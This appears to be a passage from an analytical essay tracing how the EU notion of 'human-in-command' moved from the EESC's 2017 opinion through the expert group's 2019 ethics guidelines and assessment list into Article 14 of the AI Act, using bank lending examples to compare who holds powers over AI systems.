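The ethics group's argument starts from the word "autonomy", which philosophers use for a person's capacity to choose their own rules and goals. The group considered the word a misnomer for machines, however advanced. It argued that because a machine has no autonomy in that sense, nobody can shift moral responsibility onto it. The conclusion is similar to the Committee's objection to electronic persons, but the reasoning is closer to that of the Catholic bishops than to Muller's argument about incentives.

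"Meaningful" implies a minimum quality of control, which "command" does not. A critic can say that the C-RAM operator with half a second to overrule a gun has some control, but not meaningful control. Someone who says that the operator is not in command must first explain what command requires. This advantage is limited, because the ethics group itself wrote that people still had to work out what meaningful human control was and how to institute it.

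The rival phrase also seems narrower, because people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody should have built. The statement covers that point elsewhere. Under the principle of autonomy, people must remain free to decide "whether, when and how to delegate" to a machine. Systems must also be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or terminate them. These passages include the power to decide on use and the power to override, and the wording of the first is close to Muller's "if, when and how".

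There is no evidence that the phrase "when and how" in the statement came from the Committee. The statement reviews a long list of other initiatives, from engineers' associations to the European Parliament, but the Committee's opinion is not among them. Two groups thinking about delegation to machines could easily have arrived at it independently.

### Muller's two rules

In the same June 2018 interview, Muller gave human-in-command a more exact meaning than it had in the opinion. She wanted two legal concepts in the EU's texts. Under the first, a human takes any high-risk decision, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine may take other decisions, but under the second concept a human must be able to explain its "reasons", and this requires a human "in command".

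The first rule partly answers the question in point 3.12 of the opinion about which decisions AI may take, by using risk as the criterion. It doesn't specify who rates the risk or whose risk counts. For example, one refused mortgage hardly matters to a bank but may matter a great deal to the family that applied.

The second rule adds accountability. Being able to explain a decision is different from having any of the three powers. A bank's data analyst might be able to explain why the software refused a loan but have no authority to grant it, while a director with that authority might not understand the software. The ethics group had worried about people becoming "moral crumple zones", put in a system only to absorb liability. An analyst who must answer for refusals but cannot change them would be in that position. Muller's words "in command" suggest that she wanted the person explaining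 the decision to have some power over it, but the rule, as Agence Europe reported it, requires only the explanation.

Taken strictly, the rule would also have excluded much of the AI of the time. IndustriAll wrote in January 2019 that no scientist could trace how a neural network, the technique behind most recent progress, had reached a given recommendation. If so, the rule would have barred neural networks from deciding anything by themselves, including which emails were spam. IndustriAll wanted to prohibit unexplainable systems only where they made decisions about people, especially workers, or formed part of safety-critical equipment such as trains and aircraft. This position combines Muller's two rules, because it makes the need for an explanation depend on what is at stake.

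### Requests to the expert group

The Committee addressed the workplace again in September 2018, in a second own-initiative opinion, on AI and jobs. According to the EESC's summary, it recommended that the coming guidelines "draw a line in the sand" for interaction between workers and intelligent machines. It also wanted transparency where employers use AI to recruit, assess and supervise staff, and it asked employers and governments to apply and strengthen the existing rules on informing and consulting workers about new technology. Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018) reported the Committee's reason, which was that people must not end up subordinate to machines.

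Subordination is a stricter test than control in one respect, because a worker may take orders all day from software that an engineer at headquarters can switch off. The Committee did not specify in its key points how much instruction by software is too much.

In January 2019, while the expert group was revising its draft, the EESC issued a two-page position paper based on its adopted opinions. The paper repeats the old formula near the top and adds the demand that a human-in-command approach "should be guaranteed", but does not specify who should guarantee it.

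The Committee also said the guidelines should include principles of transparency for AI systems that hire employees or assess and control their performance, and should protect workers' rights over the processing of their data, without discrimination. It did not ask the expert group to write human-in-command into the guidelines, although Muller, by then a member of that group, could raise it there.

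## December 2018 to 2020: how the expert group defined human-in-command

Catelijne Muller was one of the expert group's 52 members, listed under both the Dutch organisation ALLAI and the Committee, but the first version of the group's guidelines, dated 18 December 2018, did not contain the phrase human-in-command. The final version of 8 April 2019 defined it alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, and researchers were still citing the three definitions in 2025.

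### Control in the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) set ten requirements for AI systems. The fourth is "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", and a footnote to it sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a system responds to a stimulus exactly as its developer programmed it to, and the developer is responsible for what it does. At the highest, it acts on its own model of the world and has to understand the rules and conventions of the setting it works in. Other things being equal, the group wrote, a more autonomous system needs more testing and stricter governance, and a system with a greater effect on society needs more or earlier human intervention. This guidance does not specify who within an organisation should intervene, or at what point.

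The requirement's last sentence is more definite, saying that a user of an AI system, particularly at work, may deviate from a decision the system has chosen or recommended. (The group called this a "predicament", presumably a slip for "principle" or "precondition".) A loan officer could therefore grant a loan against the software's advice. The group gave this power to override to the person using the system, not to that person's employer. It did not address what happens to an officer who deviates and is wrong. A month later, IndustriAll said that managers stop deviating because they fear that outcome.

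The group defined human autonomy as freedom from subordination to AI systems or coercion by them. The Committee had cited much the same freedom three months earlier when it asked for a "line in the sand" at work. Under the autonomy principle, consumers and users have a right to decide whether to be subject to direct or indirect AI decision-making, to know that they are dealing with it, and to opt out and withdraw. Footnote 13 to this passage makes the boldest statement about work, that people may decide, both "individually and collectively", how AI works in their workplace. It also suggests protecting employees who use AI, so that they keep their own capacity to make decisions.

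"Collectively" goes further than anything the Committee had written about the individual worker, because it would let staff decide together how, for example, scheduling software allocates their shifts. "Individually" can conflict with this, since one nurse may dislike the schedule that the others have agreed on, and the group did not explain which should prevail. The footnote also covers only how AI operates at work. The main text addresses whether the employer should introduce it at all only indirectly, through the right to opt out.

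The draft gave little space to the question of whether to use AI at all. According to its summary, AI's benefits outweigh its risks on the whole. Most of the text is about building and using AI well. The members raised the possibility of not using it mainly in a list of "critical concerns", which included covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. They reported that they could not agree on how serious these concerns were. For weapons, they used the rival phrase "meaningful human control".

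### Who added the phrase

The public had six weeks to respond to the draft. It received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group also met representatives of the member states on 22 January 2019 and held four meetings of its own between that day and 19 March.

Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains several of the changes that followed. Commenters wanted more coherence between the chapters, more attention to context, and guidance for when two principles conflict. They thought "made in Europe" was too narrow an aim, since AI from elsewhere affects Europeans too. Many complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, so the group appointed a small legal task force to review the text. Smuha does not list human oversight among these changes or mention the three approaches.

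Muller's membership only partly explains the phrase's inclusion, because she was already a member when the draft came out without it. The phrase also became more common after the draft. In January 2019 the Committee's position paper, IndustriAll's policy brief and the report of the ILO's commission all used it. Thiébaut Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation in the group, was also likely to introduce it, since IndustriAll had cited the confederation's 2017 resolution for the same idea.

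If Muller did propose the phrase, the final passage on oversight still left out both rules she had asked for in June 2018. She had wanted a human to take every high-risk decision, and a human "in command" to be able to explain the decisions left to machines. Her influence would also explain only one of the three terms. The other two, which use the word "loop", were already common in the debate on weapons, and any of the engineers, lawyers or ethicists in the group could have suggested them.

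The words "when and how" in the final definition have two possible sources: Muller's "if, when and how", and the European Group on Ethics' statement that people must stay free to decide "whether, when and how" to delegate to a machine. Smuha reports that a representative of the ethics group presented that statement at the expert group's first meeting in June 2018, and that the members built on it throughout their work. The expert group dropped the opening "if" or "whether", which referred to the choice of whether to use AI.

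It is still unclear who added human-in-command, and why. The label most likely came from the Committee or the unions, through a member or a commenter, but this is an inference from dates and wording. Better evidence would have to come from the comments, which the Commission published where their writers agreed, or from the feedback summary that the group released with the final guidelines.

The group's procedure may explain the form of the addition better than its source. The members had to adopt the text by consensus, so no bloc could outvote another. Each member could write a dissenting opinion, and none did, although according to the first page they did not necessarily all agree with every statement. The group included a trade unionist, a bank lobbyist and a roboticist, who could all accept a sentence that lists three approaches and prescribes none. This does not show that industry weakened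 the sentence, because Smuha found that the divisions on the most controversial points, such as whether to treat artificial general intelligence as a risk, often did not follow the interest groups.

### The definition, clause by clause

The final guidelines define human-in-command in two parts. The first is a capability to oversee everything the AI system does, including its wider effects on the economy, society, law and ethics. The second is being able to decide "when and how to use the system in any particular situation". Some examples follow. The web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the passage.

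Oversight here is a capability, so a bank's board that could review its lending software but never does would still meet the first part of the definition. The Committee's opinion had the same weakness in the versions where people are only "able to" retain control. However, the expert group was unusually broad about what people should be able to oversee. A loan officer can tell whether one refusal looks wrong, but someone who oversees economic and societal impact has to notice that lending has nearly stopped in one part of a city, even if each refusal was defensible.

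The two parts seem to need different people. Few loan officers can see how software affects a whole city, and a bank's board sees only its own lending, so a regulator or a parliament may be better placed to oversee the wider effects. But none of these bodies is present when someone has to decide whether to use the software on a particular application. The group joined the two parts with "and" but did not say who should hold command. The most likely candidate is the organisation that uses the system, with a board that watches the overall effects and staff who decide individual cases. The Committee's passages on command barely mentioned such organisations, but the group's draft had already addressed its guidance to everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI.

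The examples, introduced by "this can include", are deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, establishing levels of human discretion during its use, and ensuring the ability to override one of its decisions. They correspond closely to the three powers of deciding on use, setting limits and overriding. This is the first text in the sequence to combine all three under the label human-in-command.

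The word "can" allows two readings. On one, the three examples are optional, and an organisation can be in command without any of them. On a more generous reading, they illustrate the choices open to whoever decides when and how to use the system. The second reading fits the verbs better, because a manager would "establish" levels of discretion and "ensure" an ability to override for other people to use. In the bank, the head of credit would decide how much freedom loan officers have to depart from the software, and the officers would then use that freedom.

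Even on the generous reading, a head of credit who is free to arrange an override is also free to decide, after careful thought, that the software's answers are final. She has decided how to use the system, so her bank satisfies the definition, although no customer can get a refusal reversed. The bank would plainly fail the Committee's 2017 test, under which people retain control over the machines at all times.

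The definition also narrows the "if" in Muller's formula. Someone may decide not to use an AI system "in a particular situation", as when a doctor sets aside a diagnostic program for a patient with an unusual condition. The definition leaves out Muller's own examples, which were whether hospitals should have the program at all and whether society wants AI to make medical decisions.

The group still addressed that larger question elsewhere in the guidelines. In a section on trade-offs, added in response to the comments, it wrote that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developing and using the system "should not proceed in that form", as Smuha quotes it. This can rule out a system entirely, but only if somebody establishes ethical grounds for doing so, whereas under "if, when and how" people could decline a system simply because they preferred to do the job themselves.

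The change is easiest to see by setting the draft beside the final definition.

| Power | Draft of December 2018 | Definition of human-in-command, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on use | Consumers and users may opt out or withdraw; workers decide individually and collectively how AI operates at work | Decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation, which can include not using it |
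| Setting limits | Systems that assist users must support the users' own preferences and limit how far they intervene | Can include establishing levels of human discretion |
| Overriding | Users may deviate from the system's decision or recommendation | Can include ensuring the ability to override a decision |

The draft scatters the powers over several pages but identifies their holders as consumers, users and workers. The final definition collects the powers in one place without saying who holds them. A loan officer loses by this change, because the December draft allows her to deviate from the software, whereas under the April definition someone else can establish her discretion.

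The final guidelines also gave people affected by a decision less protection than the draft had. The group based that protection on the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The draft's right had also covered "indirect" AI decision-making, so a customer could have invoked it more easily when a loan officer made the final decision but relied heavily on a software score.

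### "May", "such as" and "or"

The sentence that introduces the three approaches is even more permissive. Oversight "may be achieved through governance mechanisms such as" human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop "or" human-in-command. "May" imposes no duty, "such as" leaves room for other mechanisms, and "or" makes the three approaches alternatives. Under this wording, a bank whose officers sign every loan decision has achieved oversight, even if nobody there ever asked whether software should judge borrowers. The Committee had wanted a human-in-command approach to be guaranteed, but the group made it one option among several.

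Summaries tend to be unclear about whether a system needs all three approaches. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a page on an Austrian site about European research, joins them with "and", which can give the impression that it does. The page also states that organisations need to ensure proper oversight of some kind. This is a fair account of the expert group's guidelines, which include human oversight in the first of their seven requirements.

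The group used its firmest wording in the passage for public enforcers, such as data protection authorities. It wrote that they "must" have the ability to exercise oversight in line with their mandate, whereas it used "may" for the people inside the organisation.

The definitions of the two loop approaches are also odd in places. The group defined human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, then added that this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It gave no examples, but nobody could approve each adjustment of an emergency brake, and few people would want to approve each message that a spam filter removes. Whether intervention is desirable is more debatable than whether it is possible. A bank could have an officer approve every loan, but whether it should depends on how much the officer adds and how long customers would have to wait.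 The group did not explain how to tell when intervention in every cycle is possible or desirable.

The remark also fits badly with the definition it qualifies, because many more systems could give a person the mere capability to intervene, for example by allowing thirty seconds to block each loan. The group seems to have been thinking of a person who acts at each step. Mitchell and colleagues define the term this way, as active participation in which people give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data.

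The definition of human-on-the-loop has a more serious problem. The term usually means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The expert group defined it as the capability for human intervention "during the design cycle of the system" and for monitoring its operation. Read literally, this definition lets a person change the system while engineers are designing it but only watch once it is running. An officer who sees the bank's software refuse a whole street and cannot stop it would meet the definition, but would be a spectator by Baum and Laux's test of whether the person can intervene.

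The group probably did not mean to remove the ability to intervene, since monitoring makes little sense unless someone can act on what it reveals. The passage does mention overriding a few lines later, but only under human-in-command, as something that command can include. Neither heading makes clear whether a supervisor must be able to stop a running system. The reference to design is useful because it covers the person who sets a lending ceiling before the software goes live. Baum and Laux later called this anticipatory control.

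### Tiers or different questions

Later writers often rank the three approaches. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), for instance, assigns human-on-the-loop to low-risk systems and says human-in-command makes people the "ultimate authority", even over high-risk or autonomous systems. The paper cites the 2019 text for both points. That text ties the amount of oversight to a system's field of application and potential risk, but it does not assign any of the three approaches to a level of risk.

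The three approaches also do not form a single scale, because their order depends on the criterion. Human-in-the-loop ranks first by closeness to the individual decision, because a person can act on every case, and human-in-command ranks last, because the person in command may never see a case. Ranking them by authority over the system reverses the order. At a bank, for example, the head of credit can withdraw the software, while the officer who signs each loan must work with whatever the bank has bought.

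The approaches make more sense as answers to different questions. Human-in-the-loop concerns whether a person can act on each decision. Human-on-the-loop concerns whether people shape the system beforehand and monitor it while it runs. Human-in-command concerns who decides whether to use the system, for what, and with how much room for human judgement. Any combination is possible. A bank may have officers in the loop for mortgages and on the loop for small overdrafts, under a head of credit who chose both arrangements. It may also have officers in the loop but nobody in command, if the software arrived in an update that no one had considered.

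*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a working arrangement of this kind in air traffic control. Front-line controllers deal continuously with the AI tools for their own sector, while supervisors follow the tools and the controllers' workload across several sectors over a whole shift. Both can override or ignore the AI's recommendations at once, and both can disable a malfunctioning system. The two roles coexist because they work at different speeds. Neither group, as described, decides whether to buy the tools, and that decision presumably lies with managers who plan years ahead.

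Part of the confusion comes from the word "loop". *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, calls the vocabulary ambiguous because many people who use it never specify which loop they mean, and adds that some of the labels may need to be combined to be useful. The bank's board is outside the loop of a single loan decision but inside the yearly cycle of buying, reviewing and renewing software, which can't proceed without its approval. On this view, human-in-command is largely human-in-the-loop applied to a much bigger decision. The definition's reference to broader impact then matters a good deal, because it identifies what the board should consider at renewal.

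This reading makes better sense of the definition than of the sentence that introduces it. That sentence offers the three approaches as alternatives, which is a mistake if they answer different questions, because one could not then replace another.

The final passage contains one real scale: the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The corresponding sentence in the draft had started from the system's autonomy. The new version is easier to apply, because an organisation can more readily find out what its staff are able to do than place a machine on a five-level scale. It also lets the organisation make up for weak oversight with testing. This is sensible for an emergency brake, but less so for a decision that people want to make themselves, because the machine still makes the decision however thoroughly it is tested.

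### From a definition to a questionnaire

The High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted its guidelines to be usable, so it attached a list of questions. The draft already contained a version in which the group asked whether a process allowed human control at each stage if needed, whether self-learning and autonomous systems had a "stop button", and who in the organisation checked that its AI would stay under "the ultimate responsibility of human beings". The group planned to test the questions on medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The deadline made this impossible, and the group was reluctant to release an untested list. According to Smuha, it therefore proposed publishing the list as a pilot version and letting organisations test it, which gave the group more time.

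The pilot list of April 2019 asked organisations to identify the "human in control" and to describe when and with what tools that person could intervene. It again asked about a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether this would end the whole process, end part of it or hand control to a person. These questions are better than the definition might suggest. A company that could not name the human in control would discover this by trying to answer. The question about aborting also covers cases where stopping halfway would be dangerous, as with software managing a patient's anaesthetic.

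The group also set out what different parts of an organisation should do. Top management was to discuss and evaluate the development, deployment or purchase of AI systems, and to hear critical concerns from staff. This finally gave the power to decide on use to a specific role. But the group offered it as advice on good governance and did not connect it to the definition of human-in-command, where it would naturally have belonged.

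The pilot ran from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the notice published with the revised list on 17 July. They could answer an online survey, give an in-depth interview or comment through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion platform.

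The revised list turned the approaches into a question about the system being assessed. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the question as whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, or whether a human-in-the-loop, a human-on-the-loop or a human-in-command oversees it. This wording makes human-in-command a person rather than a capability, as it was in 2019. A company can answer by naming a manager, which is useful when something goes wrong. But the 2019 definition also covered decisions about using the system, and a manager who oversees the software may have had no part in those.

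An organisation that fills in the list once a system is running will find it awkward to conclude that it should not have bought the system. But the group intended the list for systems that an organisation is still developing or buying, so a careful company could ask the question early enough.

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an early trial of the revised list on SMIRK, a driver-assistance system, and found that several questions on human agency and oversight did not fit. The paper explains that a driver deals with the car as a whole and should not have to handle separate messages from dozens of its subsystems. It suggests moving the questions about direct contact with people into their own section. The driver commands the car in the ordinary sense, but the carmaker decides which assistance systems go into it and how they behave. A list that assesses one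 AI system at a time can easily miss this division of control.

### Objections and replies

The organisations that tried out the list had mostly practical objections. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, sorts their feedback under feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules. The group responded with a shorter list that lets users skip questions that do not concern them, avoids duplication, separates legal obligations from recommendations and uses fewer adjectives open to interpretation. Organisations may also use only the parts they find relevant and add to the list. This makes the list easier for businesses to use and also lets them leave out the question about command.

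A harsher complaint was that the terms mean too little. The Next Web, a technology news site, rated the requirement on human agency and oversight "poor" and called the three approaches "wildly subjective", with a heavy reliance on marketing and corporate jargon. The complaint is partly right, because the group set no minimum for any of the approaches, and a company that wants to claim a human in command can nearly always find one. But the terms do lead to questions with factual answers, such as whether the loan officer can block a refusal and whether the bank's minutes record a decision to use the software, although nobody outside the bank was entitled to ask them.

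Civil society organisations focused on that point. Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now was a member of the expert group. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now supported the group's aims but insisted that a voluntary framework could only be a first step and that the EU now had to turn to human rights. Others suspected "ethics-washing", the use of ethical principles to keep binding rules away.

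Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law, so the critics were blaming the wrong people. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that the guidelines explicitly do not replace current or future regulation. This is a convincing defence of the group, though it comes from the person who coordinated its work. Even so, neither the loan officer nor the refused customer could enforce human-in-command against anyone.

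Smuha's better evidence is the set of policy recommendations that the same experts published in June 2019. They called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns, and wanted the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. By the time Smuha's article appeared that August, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office.

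## 2020 to 2026: what the AI Act kept and what it left out

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI to consult on how it might turn the expert group's voluntary requirements into law. It proposed a law in April 2021, and three years of negotiation produced the AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The phrase human-in-command does not appear in the passages on human oversight in any of the three texts, but the Act includes part of the 2019 definition almost word for word.

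### Four forms of oversight

The Commission's White Paper proposed regulating mainly high-risk applications, where both the sector and the use made serious harm likely. Hospital appointment software would normally not count as high-risk, although health care is a risky sector. Software that affects recruitment or workers' rights would always count as high-risk.

Human oversight was one of six kinds of requirement for these applications, and the Commission gave four examples of it. A person might have to approve a result before it takes effect, so that only a human can reject a claim for social security benefits. A result such as the refusal of a credit card application might take effect at once, as long as a person can review it afterwards. A person might watch the system and be able to switch it off, as in a driverless car. Designers might also build in constraints, such as making a driverless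 car stop when visibility is too poor for its sensors.

This list is clearer than the expert group's definitions. The first example is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and the fourth is what they call anticipatory control. The third includes the power to deactivate a running system, which the 2019 definition of human-on-the-loop left unclear. But in all four examples, somebody has already decided to use the system. Human-in-command, the only one of the expert group's three approaches that covered that decision, has no counterpart in the list.

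Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, was the only technology whose use the Commission left as an open question. It promised a broad European debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify that use.

The Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence also covered the organisations that use AI, which the European Economic and Social Committee's 2017 opinion had hardly mentioned. The Commission wrote that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk. For example, a developer can test a lending model before selling it, but has little control over what a bank does with it afterwards. The AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer follows this reasoning.

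### Article 14, point by point

The 2021 proposal put human oversight in Article 14, where it stayed. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The article does not include workers' autonomy and control, which the Committee had put next to "human-in-command" in 2017, as a separate purpose.

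The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The 2021 proposal had "fully" instead of "properly". The weaker word is more realistic because neural networks are so opaque. A bank's overseer could meet this standard by knowing, for instance, that the lending software performs badly on self-employed applicants.

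Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the hardest of the five points to design for, because a provider can display a warning, but an officer who has dismissed it hundreds of times is unlikely to still be thinking about the bias.

Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly, using the tools available. A loan officer who sees a score of 640 has to know whether it estimates the chance of default or only ranks the applicant against others.

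Point (d) covers deciding, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) covers intervening in its operation or interrupting it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The final text adds that the system must halt in a safe state. The expert group had already raised this concern in its 2019 questions about aborting an operation.

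Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the only case in which Article 14 itself requires human confirmation before action. National or EU lawmakers can lift the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match in those fields can do great harm.

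### What survived of the 2019 definition

Article 14(4)(d) repeats the words "in any particular situation" from the expert group's definition of human-in-command. It also keeps two of the definition's three examples, deciding not to use the system and overriding it. The match is too close to be a coincidence, especially since the Commission set up the expert group and later drafted the proposal.

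The 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI say that human command "can include" the ability to override a system's decision. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make an override possible. It also adds the power to reverse an output, which matters when, for example, a bank has already sent an applicant a refusal.

The AI Act gives the power to set aside a high-risk system's answer to the person assigned to oversee it. The 2019 definition of human-in-command did not say who held this power, so a bank's head of credit could have made the software's answers final. The Act prevents this by requiring that at least one person at the bank be able to set an answer aside.

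But the bank chooses who oversees the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and does not say that these people must deal with customers. The bank could assign a small team at headquarters and instruct its loan officers to follow the software. The December 2018 draft of the guidelines was broader, since it allowed any user, particularly at work, to deviate from a system's decision.

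It is also unclear how much authority an overseer needs. An overseer clearly has too little if the bank forbids them to reverse refusals, but the answer is less clear if they need a second signature to do so or may do so only five times a month.

Article 14 omits the rest of the 2019 definition. It does not require the overseer to consider the system's wider economic and societal impact, or empower her to set levels of discretion for colleagues. The definition included deciding when and how to use the system, but Article 14 lets the overseer decide only whether to use it in a particular case. An overseer who thinks the bank should never have bought the software can disregard its answers one at a time, but Article 14 gives her no say over the contract.

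### The three powers in the Act

Other articles contain some of what Article 14 leaves out, as the table shows.

| Power | Where it is in the Act | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on use | Article 5 (prohibitions); Article 27 (assessment before use); Article 14(4)(d) (a particular situation) | The legislature; the deployer; the assigned overseer |
| Setting limits | Article 14(3) (measures built in or specified beforehand); Article 26 (use according to the instructions) | Mainly the provider, then the deployer |
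| Overriding | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) (outputs and stopping); Article 26(5) (suspending use) | The assigned overseer; the deployer |
| All three, as a general principle | Recital 27 (human control and oversight) | Nobody in particular, since it is not binding |

Article 5 is the part of the Act that comes closest to Muller's "if", because in it the legislature bans certain uses for every deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A bank may not use software to read its clerks' moods, even with good human oversight. The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, was added only in 2026, so the list can grow. The list does not cover autonomous weapons, which the Committee rejected most clearly in 2017, because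 the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

For everything else, the choice stays with the deployer. Article 26 regulates how a deployer uses a high-risk system it has chosen. The deployer must assign overseers, follow the provider's instructions and, according to a summary by the German engineering association VDE, suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The organisation can therefore stop the whole system, a power that a single overseer may not have. Because suspension is also a duty, a bank that discovers a serious risk can't keep using the software just because it saves money.

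Article 27 comes closer to the original decision. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge credit or to price life and health insurance must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, they must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

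A bank that fills in this assessment honestly may well decide against the software. But Article 27 does not set a level of risk at which the bank must abandon it, and the authority does not have to approve the bank's plan. The assessment concerns harm to rights, so it gives no say to a community that would simply prefer people to judge its loan applications.

The AI Act mentions the expert group's work by name in Recital 27. Recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. This one recalls the group's seven principles, which it calls non-binding, and describes human agency and oversight as meaning that AI is a tool that serves people and that humans can appropriately control. The word "tool" is close to the Committee's "machines remain machines". The legislators encourage people to use the principles in voluntary codes and standards.

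### "The prerogative of humans"

The Committee had asked for much more. Catelijne Muller was again rapporteur for its opinion on the proposal (INT/940), which members adopted on 22 September 2021 by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The opinion, published in German as the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), welcomes the proposal's aims and most of its structure. Its main objection is to an assumption behind the requirements for high-risk systems.

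In point 3.4, the Committee separated the question of whether the requirements really protect health, safety and fundamental rights from the question of whether people want AI to take over most decisions at all, even in policing and the courts. Compliance can settle only the first question, but the Committee thought the Commission had assumed that AI could largely replace human decisions once a system met the requirements. The EESC's *AI in Europe* quotes Muller's complaint that the proposal lacked "the human prerogative of decision making".

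In *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, the EESC invoked human-in-command to ask that the Act ensure certain decisions "remain the prerogative of humans". These were decisions with an ethical dimension and legal or societal effects, particularly in justice, policing, social services, health care, housing, finance, employment and education.

This was the most concrete legal demand the Committee had yet attached to the phrase, but it was not the list that point 3.12 of the 2017 opinion had called for. It names fields, each containing thousands of different decisions. Refusing a mortgage and blocking a suspicious card payment are both financial decisions with legal effects, but few customers would want to wait for a human to make the second.

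The Committee also noted in point 4.18 that workers would carry out the oversight, so they needed training and protection from demotion or dismissal if they rejected the system's output. IndustriAll had described the same concern in 2019. Article 26 now requires overseers to have training and authority, but it does not protect them if their employer dislikes the result.

There is a good case for the Commission's approach. In the White Paper, it wanted effective rules that were not so prescriptive that they overburdened companies, especially small ones. A fixed list of decisions reserved for humans would soon be outdated and would stop people from using AI where it makes fewer mistakes than an overworked official. It would also guarantee less human control than it appears to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form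 of control, and argues that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. A benefits office required to leave every refusal to a human might hire people only to sign refusals. The Act focuses instead on whether the overseer can do the job, and EU data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

This answer works better for credit than for courts. A loan applicant mostly wants a correct and fair decision, and may not mind who makes it. Better oversight may not satisfy a defendant, who may want a human judge even if software would make fewer errors, because a sentence is also a judgement by the community.

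The final text came somewhat closer to the Committee's position. The proposal had banned social scoring only by public authorities, and the legislators extended the ban to private organisations, as the Committee wanted. They banned emotion recognition at work and in education, though the Committee had asked for a ban almost everywhere. They added the fundamental rights assessment and moved the requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority from a recital into Article 26. They also gave people a right to complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation of the AI's role.

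The AI Act adopted very little of what the Committee wanted on decisions reserved for humans. Recital 61 states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. This is nearly the wording the Committee wanted, but it covers only one of the Committee's eight fields and appears in a recital, not a binding article. The Committee also wanted independent assessment of every high-risk system, but providers can assess their own products for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

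### Oversight as a role on the loop

Baum and Laux argued in March 2026 that human oversight in the AI Act is a form of human-on-the-loop with a standard of quality attached. They reason that to oversee something is to supervise and monitor a process that is already running, and to intervene when necessary. Because the process could continue without the overseer, they see her role as a switch that can be used to intervene in it.

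Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 of the AI Act with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose rule on solely automated decisions appears to require a human in the loop. An officer who signs every refusal without reading it would be in the loop but provide no oversight. A colleague on the loop, who monitors automatic refusals, understands them and reverses the bad ones, would provide substantial oversight. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-designed role on the loop under Article 14 can protect people better than a perfunctory role in the loop.

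The argument fits most of Article 14, except the rule on biometric matches, which requires two people to act before anything happens. Point (b) also refers to systems that only make recommendations to people who then decide. The argument could still hold if such a person is seen as having two roles. A loan officer, for example, makes the decision, but as an overseer she also watches how the software behaves over many decisions and can have it stopped. The Act does not require the same person to do both.

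If Baum and Laux are right, the absence of human-in-command from Article 14 follows from the on-the-loop role it gives the overseer. That role begins when the system is running, after whoever chose the system has already decided whether to use it.

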